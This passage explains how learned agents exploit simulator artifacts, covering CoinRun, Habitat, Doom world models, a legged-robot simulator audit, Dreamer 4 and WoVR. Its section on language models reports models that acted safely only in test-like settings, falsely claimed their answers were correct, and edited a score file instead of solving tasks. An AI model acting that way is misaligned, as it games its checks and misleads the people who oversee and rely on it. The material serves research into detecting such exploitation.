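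Recent learned simulators show much higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced a leaderboard of real-robot tests in a neural simulator and found a Pearson correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four manipulation tasks, but its policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so, unlike the Habitat agents, they were not rewarded for exploiting the simulator's errors. A correlation measured on one set of policies may collapse once researchers optimise new policies against the same simulator.

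### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization is easiest to see in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left and has to get past pits, monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

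The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Throughout training, going right and getting the coin had required the same behaviour.

An agent that isn't seeking the coin can still collect it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A scripted policy that only moved and jumped to the right ran into the coin in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind the agent. Their paper promotes a proprietary method for correcting the problem, but its account of the uncorrected agent agrees with the original study.

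The agent might have learned to head for the end wall instead of simply going right, since the coin was next to that wall in every training level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character walk through the wall, and the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Training had also produced a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin from the same levels. It gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference.

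### How much variety removes the cue

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising only 2% of levels made agents pursue the coin far more reliably, and randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins only within the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Two percent isn't a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between zero and 2%. They trained agents in three grid mazes of their own, with shares as low as one level in 100,000:

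- In the first maze, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner. The agents went to the corner instead until about 10% of levels had the cheese somewhere else.
- In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the agents learned to go for the cheese when about 1% of levels separated the two.
- In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests, which were the only source of reward. Keys were scarce in most training levels. The agents went on collecting more keys than they needed until about 10% of levels had plenty of keys and few chests.

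An earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues also suggests that moving the goal only slightly from its old position can be too little variety. They placed the cheese at random inside a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can cope with new levels, already put the coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues inherited that cue from the game's original designers, but they planted the one in the maze, where the cheese originally appeared in a random place. CoinRun is therefore closer to an accidental artifact than a purpose-built trap would be, because a sensible design decision gave agents a substitute for the goal.

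Even so, these experiments show that an agent can adopt such a cue and stay competent, but they don't measure how often agents adopt the cues that simulators contain by accident. In CoinRun the cue was simple and matched the goal perfectly in every training level, and the researchers then chose the one change that would separate the two. An accidental cue is usually less reliable and competes with many others. Some agents rely on such cues, as the Sonic agents may have done with the timer, but the platform-game agents barely used the scrolling photograph they trained in front of.

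### Why the training score looks the same

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why training does not reveal the problem. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at the substitute goal is also best at the true one, as in a CoinRun level with the coin at the end. If all training levels are like this, an agent that optimally pursues the right-hand wall earns the same return as one that optimally pursues the coin.

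Testing an agent on new levels doesn't reveal its reliance on an artifact if the levels come from the same generator. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels and could handle ones they had never seen, as long as the coin was at the end. An engineer who held back 1,000 levels for testing would have found no difference between the two agents.

A few distinguishing levels may not change the score enough for anyone to notice. If the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, pursuing the substitute lowers the average return by at most $\alpha$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return may produce one that pursues the substitute in the target setting as well as any policy can. They do not prove that this outcome is likely.

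In CoinRun the loss of return is even smaller, because an agent that runs right picks up many coins by chance. If the coin moves in 2% of levels and the agent misses it in 45% of those, it loses 0.9% of its return. A loss that small is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs, although in this game it was enough for the agents to learn from.

Exploiting false physics, such as by wall sliding, can even raise the training score. The reward becomes informative again when it is measured in the target setting. Langosco and colleagues use this measurement to distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly written reward. An agent that exploits a bad reward keeps scoring well after deployment, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward falls when the coin is moved. On a physical robot, however, the same reward may be impossible to calculate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated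 rewards often use information that a real robot lacks, such as an exact record of collisions.

### Why it is hard to blame the artifact

In CoinRun, researchers changed only the coin's position, so they knew what had caused the agent's failure. A robot that leaves its simulator encounters every difference between simulation and reality at once, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify.

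Aljalbout and colleagues list the symptoms that each kind of difference tends to produce, and many overlap. Jerky movement may come from slow motors or communication delays. Instability may come from worn parts, hidden filters in the motor's control software, or a controller that runs at a different rate than in simulation. A failed grasp may come from simplified contact forces or collision shapes that don't match the object.

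Suppose a robot arm knocks over a mug. If its motors respond 50 milliseconds late while the hand moves at half a metre per second, the hand is 25 millimetres out of place, which is enough to cause the accident. Too little friction on the fingertips or random error in the depth camera could also cause it, as could a policy that had learned to steer by the simulator's noise-free depth readings of the rim. Only the last of these involves reliance on an artifact, and a video of the mug falling would not show which cause was responsible.

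Before testing, Kadian and colleagues had to improve the robot's estimate of its own position. The estimate came from its wheels and motion sensors and had an average error of about 40 centimetres, twice the distance within which the robot had to stop of its goal, so an agent could have navigated perfectly and still failed most trips. They replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 centimetres. The accuracy of the simulated replica also mattered. When they deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces, the correlation between simulation and reality fell by 23%.

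With a replica, an engineer can split the performance gap into two parts. Let $J_{\text{sim}}$ be an agent's score in the original simulator, $J_{\text{fixed}}$ its score after someone removes the suspected artifact, and $J_{\text{real}}$ its score on the robot. Then

$$J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}} = (J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{fixed}}) + (J_{\text{fixed}} - J_{\text{real}})$$

The difference in score between the original simulator and the corrected one is the effect of the artifact, because nothing else changed. The difference between the corrected simulator and the robot combines all the other effects. The Habitat agent that used estimated depth and trained with sliding had efficiency scores of 0.80 in the original simulator, 0.44 in the corrected one and 0.58 on the robot. Sliding therefore accounted for a drop of 0.36, and the other effects offset 0.14 of it, leaving a total gap of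 0.22. Each robot score comes from only 45 trips, so some of the 0.14 may be chance.

Because errors can cancel, it is also risky to conclude from good transfer that a policy ignores an artifact. The split works only for an artifact that somebody already suspects and can switch off. An engineer who did not know about sliding would have seen nine agents with different performance losses and several plausible explanations, including a poor model of motor noise. Kadian and colleagues also suspected their noise model, since the simulator matched reality best without it.

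### Language models in flawed environments

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, and those training environments can contain errors just as robots' can. The environment may be a program that poses a problem and scores the answer. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports experiments that a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The team built four training environments, each with a deliberate loophole.

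1. One environment presented harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely in test-like situations and unsafely elsewhere, relying on style and not on whether the request was harmful.
2. Another asked models to report whether their own answers were correct, and checked the reports only occasionally. Models learned to claim that they were right regardless.
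3. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and capable models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful or coherent.
4. The last required models to submit code inside a structured file that also held the score. Models learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

IBM Research states that exploits emerged "almost all the way across the board", in a mix of base models, models tuned to follow instructions and models that write out their reasoning, but it gives no rates. Models found the writing-style and self-grading loopholes by chance, were rewarded, and then used them more often. Word overlap was rewarded from the start, so models didn't have to discover that exploit.

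The writing-style environment is the closest to CoinRun, because in both an incidental feature stood in for the property that mattered. The word-overlap environment had a faulty reward, even though IBM Research presents the whole project as evidence that flaws in the environment can mislead models when the reward is correct. All four loopholes were deliberate, so the results show how readily these models exploit a loophole that exists, but not how many exist by accident in commercial training environments.

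The team also found that models that had learned one exploit generally succeeded at others or discovered them faster, and that a "student" model trained on the output of a cheating "teacher" cheated more often. This fits Lambert's point that software agents lack the protection that the reality gap gives robots, since a language model that has learned to look for an editable score may find one in another program. IBM Research adds that cheating often rose alongside genuine improvement at the task, so a developer who tracked only task performance would have seen only the improvement.

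## How agents exploit learned simulators

Most of the exploits described so far depended on hand-written rules, such as the movement force that let hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes. A learned simulator instead continues the patterns in the recordings it was trained on, and it makes errors wherever those patterns are a poor guide to what would really happen. One error can lead to more because the simulator takes its own predictions as input. Errors are most likely in situations that the recordings don't cover, and a policy keeps reaching new situations as it trains.

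### How small errors grow

Training usually takes a learned simulator one step at a time, starting each step from a recorded state. Once the simulator replaces the real environment, there is no recording to supply the next input. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) describes a prediction $h$ steps ahead as the same function $f$ applied again and again:

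$$\hat s_{t+h} = f(\dots f(f(s_t, a_t), a_{t+1}) \dots, a_{t+h-1})$$

Only the starting state $s_t$ comes from the real environment, so every later prediction inherits the errors of the ones before it.

How fast the error grows depends on how the simulator responds to a slightly wrong input. Suppose that each step adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$, and that two inputs a small distance apart lead to outputs at most $L$ times as far apart. The error after each step is then at most $L$ times the previous error plus $\varepsilon$, and after $H$ steps it is at most

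$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this form and credits it to Asadi and colleagues.

Suppose three simulators each misplace a robot's hand by 1 millimetre at each step, so they are equally accurate one step ahead. Over a rollout of 50 steps, their maximum errors depend on $L$. If $L = 1$, old errors persist without growing, and the hand is at most 50 millimetres out of place. If $L = 1.1$, old errors grow, and the limit is 1.16 metres. If $L = 0.9$, old errors fade, and the total never exceeds 10 millimetres.

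The formula gives the worst case, and errors can cancel. Drift does not always spoil training. A policy may still learn to walk in a simulator where the robot ends up half a metre from where the real one would be, provided the simulated robot moves in a physically plausible way.

How much the error grows also depends partly on the simulator's design. *Embodied Graph* (2026) compares its simulator with DreamerV3, a widely used learned simulator and agent, by running both for up to 500 steps from the same starting state. The new simulator's error stayed nearly constant. But this result applies to the action sequences in the test, and an agent that learns in the simulator may choose very different ones.

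### Where the recordings run out

The recordings predate the new policy, so they show the behaviour of another policy, such as a person playing the game, an older controller or a program that presses buttons at random. Each update to the new policy changes which states it visits.

A hypothetical robot walks 0.2 metres per second faster for each degree it leans forward, until it topples at 8 degrees. A simulator trained on recordings of leans from 0 to 5 degrees fits them perfectly. If it extends the same linear trend beyond 5 degrees, it predicts a speed of 2 metres per second at 10 degrees and 4 at 20. A policy rewarded for speed in this simulator will lean as far as it can, and a real robot that copied it would fall. No test on the recordings could reveal the error, because the simulator is accurate over the range they cover.

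A network could instead wrongly predict that the robot slows down beyond 5 degrees. The policy would then stay within the recorded range and lose at most a little speed between 5 and 8 degrees. Training steers the policy away from regions that the simulator undervalues and towards regions that it overvalues, so errors in the agent's favour have a disproportionate effect.

One remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment, record what happens and retrain the simulator with the recordings, which cover the states that the policy has started to visit. *Physical AI* observes that such interaction can widen coverage, while an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings remains limited by them. But collecting new recordings this way means running a half-trained policy on a real robot, which a simulator is meant to avoid.

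### The Doom agent and the monsters that never fired

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the best-known case of this kind of exploitation in their 2018 paper *World Models*. Their agent played a scenario from the game *Doom* in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about 60 seconds. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

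They recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that moved at random, and built the agent from three networks:

- A vision network with 4.4 million weights compressed each frame into a code of 64 numbers.
- A memory network with 1.7 million weights predicted the next code from the current one, the player's action and a running summary of the past. It also predicted whether the player was about to die.
- A controller with only 1,088 weights chose each action from a weighted sum of the current code and the memory network's summary.

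Once the first two networks were trained, the memory network could replace the game. It produced a stream of codes, and the controller learned from these without any real frames. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of controller weights and favoured those that kept the agent alive longest.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. In the real game, the player can't make a fireball vanish by moving. In the learned simulator, a fireball is only a pattern in the memory network's state, and the player's action is an input to the calculation of the next state. Certain movements happened to produce a next state without a fireball.

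The design made such movements easier to find because the controller received the memory network's hidden state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's own memory, and they write that the agent could therefore look for ways to manipulate the hidden state directly. A hand-built simulator can have the same flaw, but only if its designer chooses to give the agent information that a player would lack. The hidden state also improved performance in a separate car-racing task, where the agent trained in the real environment. Adding it to the controller's input raised the average score from 632 to 906.

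### Temperature

The memory network outputs a probability distribution over the next code. The distribution combines several overlapping bell curves, so it can represent distinct events, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. The simulator draws the next code from this distribution, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. At $\tau = 1$, the simulator uses the distribution as the network learned it. Lower values favour the most likely outcomes, and higher values make unlikely ones more common.

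The usual method raises the probability of each bell curve to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the curve for "fires" has a 10% probability and the curve for "holds fire" has 90%. At $\tau = 0.5$, the chance of firing drops to 1.2%. At $\tau = 0.1$, it is about 3 in 10 billion, so a monster would almost certainly never fire in 2,100 steps. At $\tau = 1.3$, it rises to about 16%.

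Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 attempts at the real game. The table shows average survival in time steps and the spread between attempts.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
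| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers that nearly always survived in the simulator did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Choosing among the five controllers by simulated score would have selected the one that did worst in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.1, however, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Nearly every policy would therefore have scored close to the maximum, leaving the evolutionary algorithm almost nothing to select for. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' terms, such a simulator is close to trivial, and a policy can learn almost nothing from it. This was not an exploit like the vanishing fireballs, which the controller caused by its own movements.

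Raising the temperature made the vanishing trick less dependable, because a movement that reliably removes a fireball when the simulator always picks the likeliest outcome will sometimes fail when the outcome is more random. It also made the game less realistic, with fireballs changing course unpredictably and the player sometimes dying for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulator was too hard for the agent to learn as good a strategy, although its scores in the real game varied less. Jakobi and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with noise in 1995.

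The best controller beat the top score on the public leaderboard at the time, 820 steps, so training in a learned simulator worked in this game. But the researchers found the best temperature by testing all five controllers in the real game, and they could not have identified it from the simulator alone. The differences between the top settings are probably real. The best setting's average of 1,092 steps has a standard error of about 56, based on a standard deviation of 556 over 100 attempts, and is 224 steps above the next-best setting's average. The standard error accounts for luck within the game but not for differences between training runs, which could be larger.

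This task is simple enough that recordings of a random player were enough for training. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop of acting, recording and retraining, because a random player would never reach most of the situations a skilled player sees.

### A walking robot and recordings without a fall

Li, Krause and Hutter introduced the Robotic World Model (RWM), a learned simulator for legged robots, in *Robotic World Model* (2025). They report that policies trained with it worked on two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. A follow-up, RWM-U, trains policies from recordings alone. It makes five predictions of each next state and reduces the reward when they disagree, to keep the policy away from states the simulator hasn't learned to predict.

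Singh (2026), an independent researcher, audited the ANYmal D version in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, published in November. Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The simulator represents the robot by 45 numbers, including the speed of its body and the angle, speed and torque of each of its 12 joints. It reads the last 32 steps and predicts the next one. The policy trains in rollouts of 100 steps, or 2 seconds.

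The original team had released one trained model and 200 seconds of recordings from a conventional simulator. In those recordings the robot trots on flat ground and never falls in the 10,000 steps. Singh trained new simulators on this data, trained policies inside them, and tested the policies in a physics model of the robot that he built in MuJoCo. To check the physics model, he ran the original team's policy in it, and the robot fell in 1 of 80 episodes.

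Policies from three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes of their physics tests. In the simulators where they had trained, they fell in at most one of 512 imagined episodes. They also earned imagined returns between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released model. That policy fell in only 10% of its physics tests. The comparison is rough because the returns come from different simulators and the rebuilt ones had no penalty for uncertainty, but it still shows that a high imagined return is weak evidence that a robot can walk.

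A separate part of the network predicts when an episode ends in a fall. Since no recorded step was a fall, a network that always predicts "no fall" makes no mistakes on its training data. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history of robots that would fall within 0.2 seconds, the simulators predicted the fall in 0 to 12% of cases.

Missing falls can't be the whole explanation, because the released model also missed all eight such falls by its own policy, yet it produced policies that could walk. The policies also differed in how far they strayed from the recordings. Singh measured the distance between the states and commands in each policy's imagined episodes and those in the training data, then divided it by the same distance for the original team's policy. The ratio was 6.6 to 7.9 for the policies that always fell and 1.9 for the policy from the released model. Only 12.8% of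 the walking and turning speeds requested during training were close to any of the 21 in the recordings.

Singh calls this model exploitation because training found a region where the simulator was wrong in the policy's favour. The evidence also fits a milder explanation. A policy that is learning to walk often becomes unstable by accident. A good simulator corrects it by showing a fall and ending its reward, but these simulators let it carry on. The policies scored well because the simulators were wrong, but the audit doesn't show whether the policies gained reward from the false physics or merely never learned to avoid falling.

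Adding the missing uncertainty penalty did not solve the problem. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five sets of predictions, as in RWM-U, and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every physics test. The rebuilt simulator had the opposite fault, predicting a fall by about step 17 of every imagined episode.

Much more data did not solve the problem either. Singh generated 6 million steps in his physics model, including noisy and random movements, and trained simulators from scratch. In one of these simulators, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 as the policy trained. The penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking, so it learned to end each episode immediately. This failure is closer to a badly balanced reward than to false physics. Singh traced part of the problem to his own design, including how he scaled the 45 numbers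 and a training run that covered only about a tenth of the data.

### Which checks foresaw the failures

Engineers usually test a learned simulator's one-step predictions on recordings held out from training. Singh's results give several reasons not to rely on this test.

Some of the simulators trained with teacher forcing, predicting single steps from true recorded states. Others trained on their own predictions for eight steps at a time. The error of the teacher-forced simulators was 0.90 times that of the others at one step, 2.0 times at 100 steps and 5.0 times at 368 steps. Over 2 seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, the teacher-forced simulators misjudged its position by 0.84 metres on average, compared with 0.51 metres for the others.

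Singh explained the reversal by starting two copies of a simulator from almost identical states and measuring how quickly they diverged. In simulators trained to predict one step, the gap grew at 0.61 per second, which would multiply a small error by about 3.4 over 2 seconds. Simulators trained to predict eight steps had learned to damp their own errors, as in the example with $L = 0.9$. Their gap shrank at 0.43 per second, to about 42% of its starting size after 2 seconds. The released model didn't fit the pattern. Its errors grew at 0.70 per second but stayed low, perhaps because it had trained on about 750 times as much data.

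One-step tests also missed damage from compression. After Singh removed the smallest 30% of a simulator's weights, the simulator kept 90% of its advantage over a "no change" forecast at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps.

None of these comparisons involved a policy, so Singh tested whether any of the checks predicts how well a policy walks. He trained the released model further on data from his physics model, saved copies at different points, and trained two or three policies in each of 18 copies. He scored each policy on how closely it followed the requested speed without falling. The original team's policy scored 0.942, standing still scored 0.069, and a policy below 0.15 counted as a failure.

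All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, but in 13 of them most of the policies failed. After 20 extra training steps at the original learning rate, the simulator no longer produced policies that walked.

The table shows how closely each check's ranking of 19 simulators (the 18 copies and the released model) matched their ranking by the walking scores of their policies. A rank correlation of +1 means the two rankings were identical, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other. Singh reports the values for the 100-step error and the last two rows, and the others follow from the differences he reports between checks.

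| Check | Rank correlation with walking (approximate) |
|---|---:|
| Prediction error, 8 steps ahead | −0.4 |
| Prediction error, 100 steps ahead | +0.2 |
| Prediction error, 368 steps ahead | +0.3 |
| Whether predicted joint angles match predicted joint speeds | +0.3 |
| Share of falls when a trusted policy runs in the simulator | +0.3 |
| How well the trusted policy follows its commands there | +0.8 |
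| How much the five predictions disagree while it runs | +0.8 |

The three simulators with the lowest eight-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest one-step error. Choosing by 368-step error or by the check on joint angles worked much better. The top three by either measure were the released model and two copies that had received only five steps of extra training.

The last three rows come from what Singh calls the walk test, which runs a policy already known to walk inside the simulator and compares the result with physics. The test also caught a simulator that would have passed ordinary accuracy tests. That simulator, one of those trained on 6 million steps, was more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the original team's policy fell in 39% of its imagined episodes inside it and in none inside the released model.

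The evidence for the walk test is promising but weak. The main comparisons of checks, which Singh had planned in advance, were inconclusive, and the walk test was a secondary measure. All 19 simulators derive from the released model, so the test may measure only how far each copy had moved from the simulator in which the trusted policy was trained. It also requires a working policy, which a team building its first simulator won't have.

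In the released model, disagreement between the five predictions ranked errors well during a rollout, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate. Engineers could correct a constant shortfall by increasing the penalty, but the estimate was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps, so no single penalty weight fits a whole rollout. Singh also tested whether signals such as inconsistent joint movements could show, during a rollout, when the simulator had gone wrong, and found that they did no better than chance.

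The audit has other limits. Singh did it alone, with AI assistance, and no independent group has reproduced it. All the data are simulated, and nobody ran a robot. Singh used his own physics model to decide whether a policy could walk, and it too drifted away from the recordings within 100 steps. He trained most policies for only 500 updates on a 2017 laptop, and even the best of them fell in 31% to 45% of the main tests. The policies that always fell came from simulators he had rebuilt with about 0.13% of the data used for the original. The released model did produce policies that walked, so the audit doesn't contradict the hardware results that Li, Krause and Hutter report. It shows that a simulator of the same design can easily fail when the data are narrower, and that its one-step accuracy reveals little about whether it will.

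### Agents that learned well in imagination

Training in a learned simulator, often called "training in imagination", has produced strong agents. A common test is collecting a diamond in the game *Minecraft*, which requires a long chain of tasks, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe, in a world that is new each time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human recordings or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Every agent in that study found diamonds within 100 million steps. DreamerV3 kept playing the real game while it learned, so if a policy began to rely on an error in the simulator, new recordings could correct that error.

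Its successor, Dreamer 4, had no such correction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, without any access to the game (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). In 1,000 real games of 60 minutes each, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and imitated the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

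The diamond figure is about seven games in 1,000, so the true rate could be from 0.3% to 1.4%. The results for the earlier steps are more informative. Training in imagination led to more frequent and faster success than imitation alone, and the gain was larger for the harder steps. Because the researchers measured success in the real game, a trick that worked only in the simulator would not have counted. The agent may have learned some such tricks, but they did not cancel out the benefit.

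Several parts of the design reduce the opportunities for exploitation:

1. **A starting policy from the recordings.** The agent first learned to imitate human players, and only then began to learn from imagined reward. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the imitating policy, so it stayed closer to the states in the recordings.
2. **Rollouts that start from real situations.** Each imagined rollout began from a recorded moment. A separate network estimated the reward that would follow after the rollout ended, so the simulator didn't have to run for the whole game.
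3. **Protection against drift.** The simulator slightly corrupted its past frames with noise before using them, which made it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. The researchers also changed what the network predicts at each step, because the usual choice let subtle errors accumulate in long videos.
4. **A simulator that does not know the task.** The agent's instructions could affect the simulated future only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the simulator could have learned that a request for a pickaxe tends to precede a pickaxe.
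5. **Ordinary recordings as well as successful ones.** Half of the training data showed players completing one of the tasks. The simulator itself learned only from the other half, a random sample of play, to avoid what Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations".

The penalty for departing from human play also discourages good strategies that no contractor used. Without better data, it would not have fixed Singh's rebuilt simulators, because his 200 seconds of recordings contain no stumbles or recoveries to imitate. Dreamer 4 had roughly 46,000 times as much recorded time, from a game where players make many mistakes.

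The Dreamer 4 simulator is not fully accurate either. It keeps a scene consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. Hafner and colleagues describe it as "far from a full clone of the game". They also asked a person to attempt 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or building a wall, in several simulators. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier *Minecraft* simulator. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed a few blocks. An agent rewarded for building in that simulator might learn to place a few blocks and wait for a structure to appear.

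## False successes in generated robot video

Since 2025, robotics researchers have been training robot policies inside video models similar to the *Minecraft* simulators. An arm that learns this way can earn a reward for picking up a banana that a real arm would drop, because the reward depends only on the generated video. A hallucinated success is one that a learned simulator shows but that the same actions would not achieve in the target setting.

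### Training on generated video

The policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first learn to imitate human demonstrations. For reinforcement learning after that, a video model stands in for the robot and its surroundings:

1. The video model starts from a few recorded frames of a scene.
2. The policy looks at the latest frame and chooses a short run of movements, often eight.
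3. The video model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next movements from those.
4. A second network, the judge, examines the generated frames and decides whether the robot has completed the task. In the simplest version the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
5. After a group of rollouts from the same starting point, training makes the movements in the successful ones more likely and the movements in the others less likely.

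The systems described here carry out the last step with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each rollout's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

In a group of eight rollouts with two successes, each success, genuine or hallucinated, scores about 1.62 and each failure −0.54.

An artifact can come from the video model or from the judge. The video model may show the banana rising with the gripper when the fingers would have closed on air. Or the video may correctly show a failed grasp and the judge may accept it, perhaps because the arm ends up in the usual place. Some systems combine the two in a single model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one such system, World-VLA-Loop, which predicts both the frames and the reward.

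Suppose a video model turns 10% of real failures into apparent successes, and the judge accepts 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures it sees in the video. Then 14% of the attempts that would fail in reality earn the reward (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05). About 37% of the rewarded rollouts are false successes if the policy would really succeed in 20% of attempts, but fewer than 2% are if it would succeed in 90%. The same simulator and judge are therefore much less reliable for a weak policy, which most needs further training.

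### WoVR and the grasp that fails in reality

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as "a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes in closed-loop interaction". In a closed loop, the policy reacts to frames that its own earlier movements produced. The paper's opening example is a grasp that succeeds in the generated frames but fails when the robot carries it out. The paper attributes hallucination to compounding errors and the policy's drift away from the recorded behaviour, and warns that reinforcement learning will exploit the resulting mistakes.

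WoVR, first released in February 2026, uses a video model with about 5 billion weights. The model always receives the first frame of the attempt along with the four latest ones, which helps it keep the layout of the scene fixed. To guard against drift, the researchers add slight noise to the recent frames during training, as in Dreamer 4, but leave the first frame clean.

For each task, WoVR also estimates when the original policy tends to go wrong and starts some rollouts from recorded frames just before that point. The video model then generates the decisive grasp or release without first generating everything that leads up to it. WoVR's version of GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a step in a 20-step rollout counts ten times as much as a step in a 200-step one.

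Finally, they update the video model as the policy changes. They first train it on 1,500 attempts by the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, train the video model on those too, and resume training the policy inside it.

Jiang and colleagues ran their main tests in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of household manipulation tasks, which they used in place of the real world. LIBERO has four sets of ten tasks, and each method could use 2,500 recorded attempts per set. The comparison included WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies on generated video but lacks WoVR's precautions, and reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO. The table gives success rates in percent for policies that began by imitating either one demonstration per task or all the demonstrations.

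| Method | One demonstration, all tasks | One demonstration, long tasks | All demonstrations, all tasks | All demonstrations, long tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO | 44.6 | 14.6 | 89.7 | 85.8 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 96.0 | 91.4 |

On the long tasks, WMPO left the one-demonstration policy's success rate unchanged, while WoVR raised it from 13.8% to 35.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute WMPO's result to a less reliable simulator, but they infer this from the final scores. WMPO's video model is also about a quarter the size of WoVR's and less accurate by every measure of video quality they used, so WoVR's advantage could come from better video, better handling of errors, or both.

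They removed some of the precautions one at a time on two of the four sets, where the one-demonstration policy began at 50.0% and the full method reached 82.5%. Starting every rollout at the beginning of the task, rather than at critical moments, gave 79.7%. Skipping the refresh gave 77.5% with the same total of 2,500 recordings, all from the original policy, and 75.8% with 1,500. The refresh therefore added about 5 points and the critical starting moments about 3, so most of the improvement remained when either one was removed.

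The researchers tested the anchored first frame only for its effect on video quality. Without it, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose from 36.7 to 73.9 over 512 frames, and objects drifted or disappeared. A disappearing object could confuse a policy, but the test did not count how many failures turned into successes.

The clearest sign of exploitation is in their training curves. Before the refresh, the policy's success rate in the video model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. After the refresh, the gap narrowed. This gap measures over-optimism directly, but it combines the video model's mistakes with the judge's.

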